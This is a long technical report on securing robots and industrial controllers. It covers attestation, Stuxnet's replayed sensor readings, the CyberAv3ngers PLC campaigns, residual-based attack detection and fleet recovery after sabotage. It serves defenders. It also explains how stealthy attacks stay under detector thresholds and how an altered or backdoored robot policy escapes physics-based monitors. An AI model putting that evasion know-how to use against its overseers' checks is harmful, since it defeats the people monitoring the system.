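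Recording every jump is too slow for a drone. ArduCopter, a widely used autopilot, makes more than 3.1 million jumps per second in flight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, estimated that existing methods would add 522% to its running time, enough to stop it from flying. Their system isolates the most important parts of the program, such as the controller that keeps the drone level, and records details only there. It also records when each part runs, because a correct command can destabilise a drone if it arrives late.

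The team showed how these records expose attacks on timing, on control and on the program's path. But checking an hour of flight took up to 10.4 minutes, and a drone with a poor connection may deliver its log only after landing, so the system is more useful for investigating attacks afterwards than for warning of them in time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues shorten the delay in *ARTO* (2026) by having the device check part of each path itself and leaving the full check to the remote verifier. They report that this stopped attacks on robotic vehicle autopilots within real-time limits.

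The computing overhead depends heavily on the method and the robot. In *Balancing Security and Schedulability*, Li, Sudvarg and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead for related defences that stop a program on the spot instead of reporting to a verifier. They tested robots, drones and self-driving software using real computers connected to simulated surroundings.

| Method | Device | Average added running time |
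|---|---|---|
| Record every jump | Drone autopilot | 522% |
| Record details in critical parts (Wang and colleagues) | Drone and rover autopilots | 6.7% to 17.2% |
| Record details in critical parts (Wang and colleagues) | Syringe pump and oxygen concentrator | 1.9% to 15.8% |
| Check jumps on the device (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues) | Unitree four-legged robot | About 0.1% |
| Check where data in memory came from (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues) | Unitree four-legged robot | About 118% |

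The jump check that had almost no overhead on the Unitree robot added about 140% to the route planning of a TurtleBot, a small indoor robot. In simulation, the TurtleBot left its planned path and hit a wall when running the more thorough memory check. A robot's maker should therefore test any runtime check with the robot moving, and should measure worst-case delays as well as averages. Wang and colleagues found no overruns when they compared the average time of each drone task with its limit, but Li, Sudvarg and colleagues found that a defence that adds little time on average can still cause long delays in the worst case.

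Special hardware can make runtime attestation faster on small controllers, but most such designs use custom chips, which are costly and complex to adopt. *RunPBA* (2025) and *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) instead use features of off-the-shelf processors. *ENOLA* also reduces the data a microcontroller has to send by an average factor of 52. In earlier designs, a compromised device could withhold its log. Newer ones interrupt the program and send the log anyway, according to *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026). In a robot, those interruptions must not delay motor commands.

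Industrial controllers can already send frequent reports with little delay. In tests by Das and colleagues, a controller that had to finish each cycle within 10 milliseconds missed no deadlines in 210,000 cycles, and its slowest response took about 0.3 milliseconds. But those reports used a small stored summary instead of hashing all the software again, and the design does not cover changes to memory after measurement, so the tests do not show that a controller can inspect its software continuously.

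### Weights that change in memory

Control-flow attestation does little to detect tampering with a policy's weights. A neural network usually carries out the same sequence of calculations whatever its weights are, so a robot's software could follow an approved execution path with altered weights and still produce a dangerous movement.

Unlike most data in memory, weights should stay the same while the robot works, so the robot can hash them again in small pieces. At 20 MB/s, a full pass over 14 GB takes just under 12 minutes and uses a hundredth of the hashing speed assumed earlier. The robot would detect a lasting change within about one pass, but it could miss a change that someone reversed before the check reached it. The hashing program has to run where an intruder in the main operating system cannot alter it. If the processor can make the weights read-only after loading, that is better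 still, because it prevents the change instead of detecting it minutes later.

### Motor controllers and sensors without a root of trust

Small embedded devices, such as a humanoid robot's motor controllers, often have no root of trust. If the main computer only requests a controller's firmware version, altered firmware can return the expected version number.

RFC 9334 allows a main device to collect evidence from its parts and send it on with its own, but each part must be able to produce evidence. A robot can avoid this requirement by keeping no permanent firmware in its motor controllers. At every start, the main computer measures one approved file and loads it into all of them, as in the four-component example. This works only if the small program that receives the file cannot be changed. Motor controllers that store their own firmware need a physical write-protect switch or, in a new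 design, a chip that can produce evidence.

Older industrial controllers have the same problem. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) explains that they are usually proprietary and their makers may be unwilling to give access to the firmware. Some researchers therefore compare a controller's behaviour with a mathematical model of what it should do. A robot could do something similar by making a small test movement at start-up and comparing the motor's current and position with the expected values. This is weaker evidence than a measurement of the firmware itself, since altered firmware could behave normally during the test.

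A sensor with intact firmware can still give false readings. The security features of ROS 2, a common robot middleware, can protect a camera image from tampering as it moves through the robot, but *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that they do not establish whether the image matches the physical world.

Attesting fleets of small machines is still at an early stage. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists lightweight attestation for drone fleets as a direction for future research. For now, a maker should write down which parts of a robot cannot attest and set its physical limits as if those parts had failed.

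### AI accelerators and policies on remote servers

A policy usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator, which has its own firmware. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can attest that firmware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each GPU combines a secret fixed in its hardware with measurements of the firmware to produce the key that signs its reports. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the verifier sends a nonce, checks the GPU's certificates and obtains the approved values from NVIDIA's service.

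A server can combine this report with evidence about its main processor. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after both sets of evidence pass, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The hardware then protects the weights in memory and on the links between chips, even from the server's operating system.

The GPU's report identifies its firmware and driver but not the model it is running. Measured software on the main processor therefore has to hash the weight file and add the hash to the evidence. Otherwise, someone could load a different model onto a genuine GPU undetected.

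These functions require data-centre hardware and trust in NVIDIA's keys, and they do not cover consumer cards, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes. They therefore suit a policy running on a remote server better than one running inside a robot. The server is then the attester, and the robot, as the relying party, should follow the server's joint targets only while it has recent evidence that the server is running the approved policy. Birkholz and colleagues list controlling dangerous physical equipment as one of the main uses of attestation.

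According to KU Leuven, findings published in 2025 and 2026 showed that people with physical access to a machine could weaken some trusted hardware. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection does not cover such attacks. This matters more for robots, which customers and repairers handle, than for servers in a locked building. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that owners endorse only the individual devices they own, instead of trusting everything from one manufacturer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes endorsement by an organisation to protect against physical attacks. An owner could withdraw the endorsement when a robot leaves for repair and restore it after an inspection.

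### Flawed software and long lists of approved values

Attestation shows which code a machine loaded, "not that the code is correct," according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's trusted hardware. Approved software that contains a bug or a backdoor therefore passes attestation, just as it passes a signature check. But once someone finds the flaw, the owner can use attestation to confirm that every affected robot has loaded the fix.

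Keeping the list of approved values up to date takes work. If a maker supports three versions of each of the four components, R₄ has 3⁴ = 81 possible values, but there are only 12 individual measurements, so the verifier can check the log entry by entry much more easily. The verifier should then check that the maker has tested that combination of versions. If a maker releases an update before publishing its approved values, every updated robot will fail verification, so publishing them should be a required step before release.

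Some files, such as joint calibrations, legitimately differ from robot to robot. RFC 9334 does not require exact matches, so the verifier can check that a calibration value or speed limit lies within an approved range. The RFC does not specify the details of approved values, but a later draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* does.

### Who decides what an owner may run

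A maker could use attestation against its own customers, for example by refusing cloud services to any robot with modified software. RFC 9334 describes a related use, in which a manufacturer releases its model to a device only after a successful check, to hide the model from attackers who may include the customer. Attestation evidence can also contain personal information and can show attackers which robots have weak firmware.

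Whoever runs the verifier decides which software attestation will accept, and that can be the owner. A university could approve its own experimental policy and still receive an alarm if someone replaced it. Other people also have a fair interest in what a robot is running, since a hospital may reasonably refuse entry to a robot with unknown software. Buyers who want to modify a robot should ask for the right to run their own verifier and add approved values, and should find out which services would stop working if they did. The maker has a good reason to keep control of the approved values for the safety controller, but a much weaker reason to control those for the rest of the robot.

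### The verifier as a target

An intruder who controls the verifier can approve altered robots or reject unaltered ones, which might halt a whole fleet. The hardware maker is also a point of failure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid evidence for a fake device. The survey also describes a past processor flaw that let an attacker forge attestations using software alone.

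The verifier adds less risk if it can do nothing else. It should not be able to send software or movement commands to robots, and it should not share accounts or keys with the update server. The fleet server can also require the verifier to attest its own software before accepting its results. If the verifier suddenly rejects half the fleet, a person should investigate before the robots all stop work.

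Better records make a dishonest verifier easier to catch. In the design by Das and colleagues, each device numbers its reports, and the server regularly signs a summary of the reports it has received. In their tests, the design revealed every missing report by the next summary. If 1,000 devices each reported once a second and the server signed a summary every 4,096 reports, that would take at most about 4 seconds. Each device also holds a secret that lets an outside auditor confirm later that a report came from the device and not from the server. When the server signed two conflicting histories, comparing them exposed the conflict in all 200 trials, but someone outside the company that runs the server has to make that comparison.

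### Changing one component at a time

To test the whole arrangement, a tester should alter one robot's bootloader, operating system, motor firmware and policy, one at a time. Secure boot may block some of these changes before the verifier can detect them, so the tester needs a development robot that reports bad software instead of refusing to run it. After each change, the verifier should identify the altered component, and the fleet server should refuse to send the robot new tasks or weights. The verifier should also reject a reply saved from before the change and a genuine reply from a different robot.

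The tester should then change a few weights in memory while the robot is running and record how long detection takes. If nothing detects the change, the owner's records should state that attestation covers only loading. The records should also list every motor controller, sensor and accelerator that cannot attest, with the physical limit that applies if its firmware is wrong. The owner should compare the verifier's list of robots with the inventory, because a robot that has never reported will not appear among the failures.

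## Noticing sabotage when screens and alarms are false

Attestation shows which software a machine has loaded, but some parts cannot attest, and others can change after loading. An owner may therefore have to detect sabotage from the machine's behavior. That is difficult when the readings and alarms come from the controller that was altered. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the best-documented example.

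### Normal readings at Natanz

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas in a thin rotor at very high speed. At Natanz, Siemens PLCs controlled centrifuges arranged in groups of 164, called cascades. Stuxnet changed the programs on those PLCs. Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

The oldest known version of the malware closed valves so that gas pressure built up inside the centrifuges. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that it ran them about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes, left them alone for about four weeks, then slowed them almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. After another four weeks, the cycle began again.

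The operators saw none of this on their screens. Ralph Langner, a German control-system consultant, explains why in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). Before closing the valves, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop. The PLC's original program received the same false readings, so its automatic protections had nothing to react to. During the speed attack, the malware suspended the original program, and the displayed speed stayed at its last normal value.

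Stuxnet also hid its changes to the control logic. When an engineer used an infected workstation to read a program back from a PLC, the malware returned the original version, so a comparison with the approved copy would have found no difference.

The malware could not control the sound of the centrifuges. Langner points out that a whole cascade sounds different when it slows down and speeds up again, and that experienced staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

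Someone submitted a copy of the valve version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and the speed version dates from June 2009. The Belarusian security firm VirusBlokAda found Stuxnet in June 2010, after a customer in Iran complained about a computer that kept restarting. Stuxnet may therefore have gone unnoticed for more than two years, although the date it first reached the PLCs at Natanz isn't publicly known. No public evidence suggests that anyone discovered it by watching the centrifuges.

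### The dispute over the damage

The usual figure of 1,000 damaged centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The paper used reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant regularly. The reports showed that Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 or early 2010, which fits the date of the speed version. In November 2010, Iran's president said that malicious software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

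The figure is an inference, because the inspectors could count missing centrifuges but could not tell why each had failed. This model of centrifuge also broke often without sabotage. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of serious damage circumstantial and notes that Iran's enrichment effort continued to grow. Iran could have lost 1,000 centrifuges and still limited the delay by replacing them quickly.

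The frequent breakages probably also helped to hide the attack, because staff could blame the damage on ordinary faults. Sabotage would be hard to notice for the same reason in a fleet of robots that often fall over.

### From defaced screens to altered limits

In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers began attacking Israeli-made Unitronics controllers in the United States and elsewhere. The group, which the FBI says is affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, left an anti-Israeli message on the devices' screens. The controllers were connected to the internet with default passwords (*IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, 2023). At Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers reportedly also shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line (Sophos, *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*).

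A defaced screen is easy to notice, but the attackers also replaced valid control logic with their own, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI and six other US agencies. The agencies add that the campaign compromised at least 75 devices and that the malicious code was still turning up in 2026. An owner who finds a defaced screen should therefore assume that the attackers changed the program too.

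The agencies published the advisory in April 2026 to warn of a newer campaign and updated it in July. Since at least March, attackers affiliated with Iran had disrupted controllers in the water and energy sectors and in local government. They copied the project files from controllers, then changed or deleted parts of the logic.

At one victim, the altered program still performed its ordinary function but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The plant could seem to work perfectly until the process exceeded those limits. The attackers also disabled shutdown and alarm logic and falsified operators' displays, so a process could become dangerous without anyone receiving a warning. The agencies have not said at how many sites this happened.

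*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, traces the same group's move from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls, and lists targets in the US and the UK. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that Unit 42 believes the attackers probably connected with standard engineering software, so their traffic could look like authorised maintenance.

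The group is also a suspect in attacks on hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026. The attackers tampered with refrigeration controllers and forced units into continuous heating and defrost cycles, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy* (2026).

The reports do not show damage at every target. The FBI and its co-authors report operational disruption and financial loss only "in a few cases", and Unit 42 does not say that any water became unsafe, as ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) notes.

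Another wave of attacks on US water utilities began in late July. The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which cut operators off from their equipment. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, reported that some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and some had to run equipment by hand for long periods. It later reported that more than 100 systems were targeted in July but that there was no significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. These statements are consistent only if "significant" means worse than a boil-water notice. It is uncertain who carried out the attacks, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July*.

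The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that at least one utility discovered altered programs during this wave because its staff noticed that the control logic differed between several sites. This comparison didn't depend on any one controller reporting accurately about itself.

### Measuring the machine from outside

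At Natanz and in the 2026 campaign, the altered controllers were also a main source of information about the process. An owner needs at least one other source that an intruder in the controller cannot change.

Two level sensors wired to the same PLC protect against a broken sensor, but an intruder who alters the PLC can falsify both readings. A sensor meant to reveal tampering needs its own wiring and its own display or alarm, and it should accept no settings from the controller it checks. It can be as simple as a float switch in a water tank, wired directly to a bell that rings at a fixed level whatever the operator's screen shows. In a supermarket freezer, a battery-powered thermometer can provide the same independent check.

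The sensor can also measure something related to the quantity of interest. These are some possible checks:

| What someone could falsify | Independent check |
|---|---|
| A centrifuge's speed | A power meter on its supply, or a microphone in the hall |
| A tank's level | A float switch, or flow meters on the pipes |
| A freezer's temperature | A separate thermometer with its own alarm |
| A robot's position | A camera on the ceiling |
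| A robot's speed | A motion sensor connected only to the safety controller |
| A robot's status | A power meter on the battery |

The battery meter is particularly useful because moving a heavy body takes energy. If a robot normally draws 60 watts when parked, and the dashboard shows it parked while the battery supplies 300 watts, something is wrong. The meter can't show what the robot is doing, but a reading like that is a reason to go and check.

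Independent sensors need maintenance, and they sometimes fail. When two readings disagree, the owner cannot tell from them alone which is wrong, but a third sensor can help identify it. Without a third sensor, it is safer to assume that the reading indicating more danger is correct until somebody has checked.

### Comparing the running program with a clean copy

Sensors reveal an altered program only once it affects the process. To find a removed safety limit before then, someone has to compare the program in the controller with an approved copy. The FBI and its co-authors advise owners to both use the manufacturer's integrity tools and compare the logic visually.

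The comparison has to include reusable modules, which are blocks of code that a program calls from many places. An attacker who edits one module can change the behaviour of the whole program while the main part looks the same. The agencies found malicious changes in these modules and added guidance on them in July.

After Stuxnet, engineers also have to consider that the workstation may hide changes to a controller's program. They should compare the program with the approved copy on a clean computer that they do not use for daily work, and keep the approved copy offline. Altered firmware could still return a false copy of the program, which is why attestation starts from hardware that software cannot change. Engineers should also check the backup, which may contain the attacker's logic if it was made after the intrusion.

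If a controller has a physical key switch, the agencies recommend keeping it in the run position. But they warn that switching to that position locks in whatever program the controller contains, so an owner who suspects tampering should check the program first.

For a robot, the same comparison covers firmware, limits, settings and weights, and hashes make it quick.

### Logs that the device cannot rewrite

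An intruder with full control of a device can delete or alter its log. At the Polish heat and power plant, the resets that restarted the plant also erased the evidence from most of the PLCs.

The remedy is to send each log entry to a separate recorder as soon as the event happens. The recorder should only add entries, never letting the device change or delete earlier ones. If the entries are numbered, like the attestation reports described earlier, any gaps will show. If the device also sends a regular "still working" message, operators can tell whether it is quiet or disconnected. An intruder can still send false entries from the moment of the break-in, but cannot remove the entries that recorded it.

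The most useful log entries record changes to the controller: a new program, a different operating mode, a changed limit or a disabled alarm. Because the attackers in 2026 used ordinary engineering tools, such an entry may look normal by itself. ThreatRoundup recommends an alert whenever a change does not match a work order. This check needs little technology, but it works only if staff write a work order for every change, including urgent ones at night.

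In a robot, the recorder could be a small separate computer that receives copies of the commands, sensor readings and software changes. In a home, it would also hold images of people's private lives, so the owner should control it and it should delete old images automatically.

### Adding up small errors

Physics-based detection compares each measurement with the value that the laws of physics predict. The difference is called the residual:

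r = measured value − predicted value.

Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors and predictions are imperfect. An alarm on any single large residual will miss an error that is modest but persistent. Many detectors therefore keep a running sum,

S = max(0, S + |r| − δ),

and raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, τ. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the usual error, so S normally stays near zero. The "max" keeps it from going below zero, since otherwise a long quiet period would give an attacker room for a large error later.

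Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres. Flow meters show 30 cubic metres an hour going in and 24 coming out, so the water should rise by 0.6 metres an hour, or 1 centimetre a minute. Every minute, the detector adds 1 centimetre to the last reading and compares the result with the new reading. It uses δ = 0.5 cm and τ = 2 cm. After the second minute, an intruder freezes the level reading.

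| Minute | Predicted (cm) | Reading (cm) | Size of residual (cm) | S (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251.0 | 251.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 252.2 | 251.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 252.9 | 251.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 252.9 | 251.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 252.9 | 251.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 252.9 | 251.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 252.9 | 251.9 | 1.0 | 2.5, alarm |

The alarm sounds five minutes after the reading freezes, when the water has risen about 5 centimetres. An alarm triggered only by a single residual above 1.5 centimetres would never sound.

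The calculation depends on flow meters that the intruder does not control. If the same PLC supplied all three readings, the intruder could make them agree, and the residual would stay small while the tank overflowed. At Natanz, a detector that used the PLC's own readings would have received the recording too.

Mo and Sinopoli (2009) proposed a way to detect old sensor readings replayed as live ones in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*. The system adds small random changes to its commands and checks that the readings respond to them. An old recording cannot contain responses to changes made after it was recorded. The random changes make control slightly less precise, and they have to come from outside the controller, because an intruder who knew them could calculate the right response.

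### Results from water plants and small robots

Much of the testing has used the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2016) describes data recorded there over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) used the normal data to train two detectors.

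| Detector | Attack time flagged | Alarms that were correct | Normal time flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 67.8% | 98.3% | About 0.2% |
| Support vector machine | 69.9% | 92.5% | About 0.8% |

The last column follows from the other two, because attacks took up about 12% of the test data. It works out to roughly two minutes of false alarms a day for the neural network and about 11 minutes for the support vector machine. The plant's staff could probably tolerate either. But about 30% of the attack time passed without an alarm. A real plant also has far fewer attacks than the test data, so a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

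A good physical model can do better. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest to detect attacks on a simulated water network. The winning team compared the readings with a hydraulic model, found all seven attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the normal hours. But the simulated network was itself a hydraulic model, so a real network with leaks and worn pumps would be harder to predict.

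Some published scores for attack detectors are misleadingly high. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that a common scoring method credits a detector with catching a whole attack if it flags any moment of it, so random alarms can score as well as sophisticated detectors. A buyer should ask how long each attack ran before the first alarm and how many false alarms the detector raised per day.

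Robots are good candidates for physics-based detection because engineers know their mass, dimensions and motors. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, derived physical models of 11 vehicles, including drones and ground rovers. Checks based on these models detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and altered control parameters, with little extra computing. Guo, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested *RoboADS* on two small wheeled robots and reported short detection delays and false-alarm rates of at most a few per cent.

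Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high for a robot that checks itself often. If 1% of checks give a false alarm and the robot runs ten checks a second, it will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The running sum helps, because the effect of an isolated error fades before the sum reaches the threshold. But even with only one false alarm per robot per month, a fleet of 10,000 robots would give staff about 330 alarms a day to investigate. At ten minutes each, that is 55 hours of work a day.

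### Changes too small or slow to trigger an alarm

An attacker who knows or guesses the threshold can try to stay below it. In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) tested such attacks on eight robotic vehicles, three of them real. Detectors based on the vehicles' physics missed the attacks, some of which sent a vehicle well off course or made it crash.

In the tank example, suppose the false reading rises by 0.6 centimetres a minute while the water rises by 1. Each residual is then 0.4, which is below δ, so S stays at zero. After an hour, the reading is 24 centimetres too low. More generally, an attacker who avoids an alarm for *n* readings can introduce a total error of at most

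*n*δ + τ,

if ordinary errors are ignored. With the settings in the example, that is 32 centimetres in an hour and more than 7 metres in a day.

Halving δ to 0.25 centimetres would roughly halve the possible error. But the ordinary residuals in the example were 0.2 and 0.3 centimetres, so the sum would climb by chance and cause frequent false alarms. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) therefore judge detectors by how much harm an undetected attacker could do at an acceptable rate of false alarms. By that measure, running sums did better than alarms on single readings. This measure is more useful to an owner than the percentage of known attacks detected, because a new attacker will not copy the old attacks.

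Comparing totals over a whole day does not solve the problem either, because a 1% error in the inflow meter makes the predicted level drift by 3 centimetres an hour, or 72 centimetres a day. A float switch at a fixed height is much better at detecting slow changes, because it responds to the actual level, however gradually the water reached it.

Robots can use fixed references in the same way. Once a day, an arm can move gently against a mechanical stop whose angle is known, and the safety controller can check that the joint sensor shows that angle. A wheeled robot can compare its calculated position with a marker on the floor. These checks limit how much error can build up from one check to the next.

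If a detector continually relearns what is normal, for example from the past month of data, a slow enough change becomes part of the baseline and goes undetected. The approved baseline should therefore stay fixed until a person decides to replace it, and the owner should keep the old one for comparison.

### What carries over to a learned policy

A given motor command should accelerate a robot's arm by a predictable amount, whether the command came from a neural network or a simple program. Residuals can therefore reveal false sensor readings and altered motor firmware in an AI-controlled robot as well as they can in any other robot.

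Checks that compare a robot's predicted motion with its measured motion can't reveal an altered policy. If the policy commands the arm to hit someone and the arm does so, the residual between prediction and measurement is zero. To detect this kind of sabotage, the owner has to judge whether the command was reasonable, which the laws of physics don't determine.

It would be easier if a policy always did the same thing in the same situation. A pump at a given speed delivers almost the same flow every time. A robot may pick up the same cup from the left or the right, and quickly or slowly, depending on the light, the clutter on the table and chance. The number of observations needed to notice a change of size Δ, when ordinary behaviour varies with a standard deviation of σ, is roughly

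n = (3σ/Δ)².

If a level reading varies by 0.3 centimetres, a single reading is enough to notice a change of 1 centimetre. If the closest distance between a robot's hand and a person varies by 5 centimetres from task to task, it takes about 225 tasks to notice that the hand now passes 1 centimetre closer on average, and about 900 to notice a change of half a centimetre. By then the robot may have done whatever the attacker wanted, and a backdoor that acts only once would not change the average.

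*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines two monitors that look for odd behaviour within a single task. One checks whether the policy's successive plans are consistent, and the other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone. However, these failures were accidental, and an altered policy could pursue a harmful goal with consistent plans.

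A clean copy of the policy gives a maker a more direct comparison. A separate recorder saves the camera images, the instructions and the commands that the robot carried out. Later, a trusted computer runs the approved policy on the same images and instructions and compares its commands with the recorded ones. The recorder must also save any random numbers the policy uses, and the comparison must allow for small rounding differences between computers. This check could reveal weights that someone altered in memory, or a program that changed the commands after they left the policy, but not a backdoor that is also in the approved copy. For a fleet that performs a million tasks a day, checking one task in 1,000 would mean 1,000 comparisons a day. A sample that small would probably miss an attack on one robot, so it should always include tasks that ended in a fall, a hard contact or a complaint.

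Owners of identical robots can also compare them with one another, which few plants can do with their equipment. If one robot brakes harder or passes closer to people than others doing the same work, staff can investigate it, just as the water utility investigated sites whose logic did not match. When an update changes the whole fleet in the same way, staff have to compare the robots' behavior with their behavior under the previous version, ideally while some robots are still running it.

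None of these methods can reliably detect a harmful command before the robot acts on it, so the robot still needs the fixed limits in its safety controller. Monitoring can then focus on finding the cause before the next injury. An alert when the safety controller intervenes more often than usual is a good start, since it is simple and does not rely on the policy.

### Replaying yesterday's data on purpose

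An owner can test its monitoring by having a tester feed the fleet dashboard an old recording from one robot while that robot moves in a closed area. The tester should also freeze a joint reading and silence an alarm. In each case, an independent sensor should alert someone within a time limit the owner set in writing beforehand. The people watching the dashboard should not know the day of the test.

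The tester should then use an ordinary maintenance account to change a speed limit without a work order, and delete the robot's own log. The separate recorder should still show both actions, and a staff member should ask about the change within a day. Comparing the robot's settings from a clean computer should also reveal the altered limit.

Finally, the tester should make one reading drift slowly until something raises an alarm. The owner should record how large the error became and check whether an error of that size could have hurt anyone. If so, the robot needs another fixed reference or a stricter physical limit. The owner should also record how many false alarms occurred in an ordinary month and how many of them somebody investigated.

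## Stopping and restoring a fleet after tampering

Once staff confirm that someone has tampered with a fleet, they have to stop the affected robots, remove the changes and get the robots working again. Intruders may have planned to obstruct this work. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors and the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, the attackers left many devices that nobody could repair remotely.

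### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December, operators at one distributor saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers. Within about half an hour, intruders had opened breakers at more than 50 substations across three companies, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

The attackers also made the repair harder by corrupting the firmware in the converters that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working computers. They erased data that workstations and servers needed to start, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with calls. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) concludes that the attackers damaged the computers, converters and backup power to interfere with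 restoration. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian state.

The companies sent engineers to work the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. At one company, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours. Restoring remote control took much longer, and crews were still operating the substations by hand more than two months later. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes the damaged converters as unrecoverable, so the companies needed spare parts as well as a clean copy of the firmware.

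### Viasat, February 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders got into the network that managed modems for Viasat's KA-SAT internet service. They sent legitimate management commands to many home modems at once and overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Tens of thousands went offline, many within 45 minutes. Britain, the EU and the US blamed Russia, as BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* notes.

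Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports no evidence that the intruders used the normal update process, so a signature check on updates might not have stopped them. Any command that can disable a device needs as much protection as an update.

Viasat examined several modems and worked out within 36 hours that someone had overwritten their memory, according to DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*. A factory reset could fully restore them. Viasat had still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March, because over-the-air repairs were not enough to get many customers back online quickly.

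The attack also cut remote monitoring and control of 5,800 central European wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). The turbines kept generating in automatic mode, and grid operators could still reduce their output through a separate connection. But Enercon could no longer see faults, so it asked owners to report them.

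By 22 March, 26 days after the attack, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms and 618 were still offline, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April it had reconnected 1,217, and more than 95% of the turbines were back online, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Enercon reconnected about 26 wind farms a day at first and 19 a day later, even though it had secured a large supply of modems. It restored some sites over the mobile network instead. Many sites had no backup connection.

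### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

The turbines could keep running safely without their remote link, so Enercon had time to repair it. Two recent robotaxi outages were more urgent, although neither is known to have been an attack.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars can cross a junction with dead lights, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

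Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area and had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some for ordinary reasons such as congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. According to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

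Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. In November 2026 it reduced its fleet before a storm and then paused service in the Bay Area, but floods still stranded at least two cars (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026).

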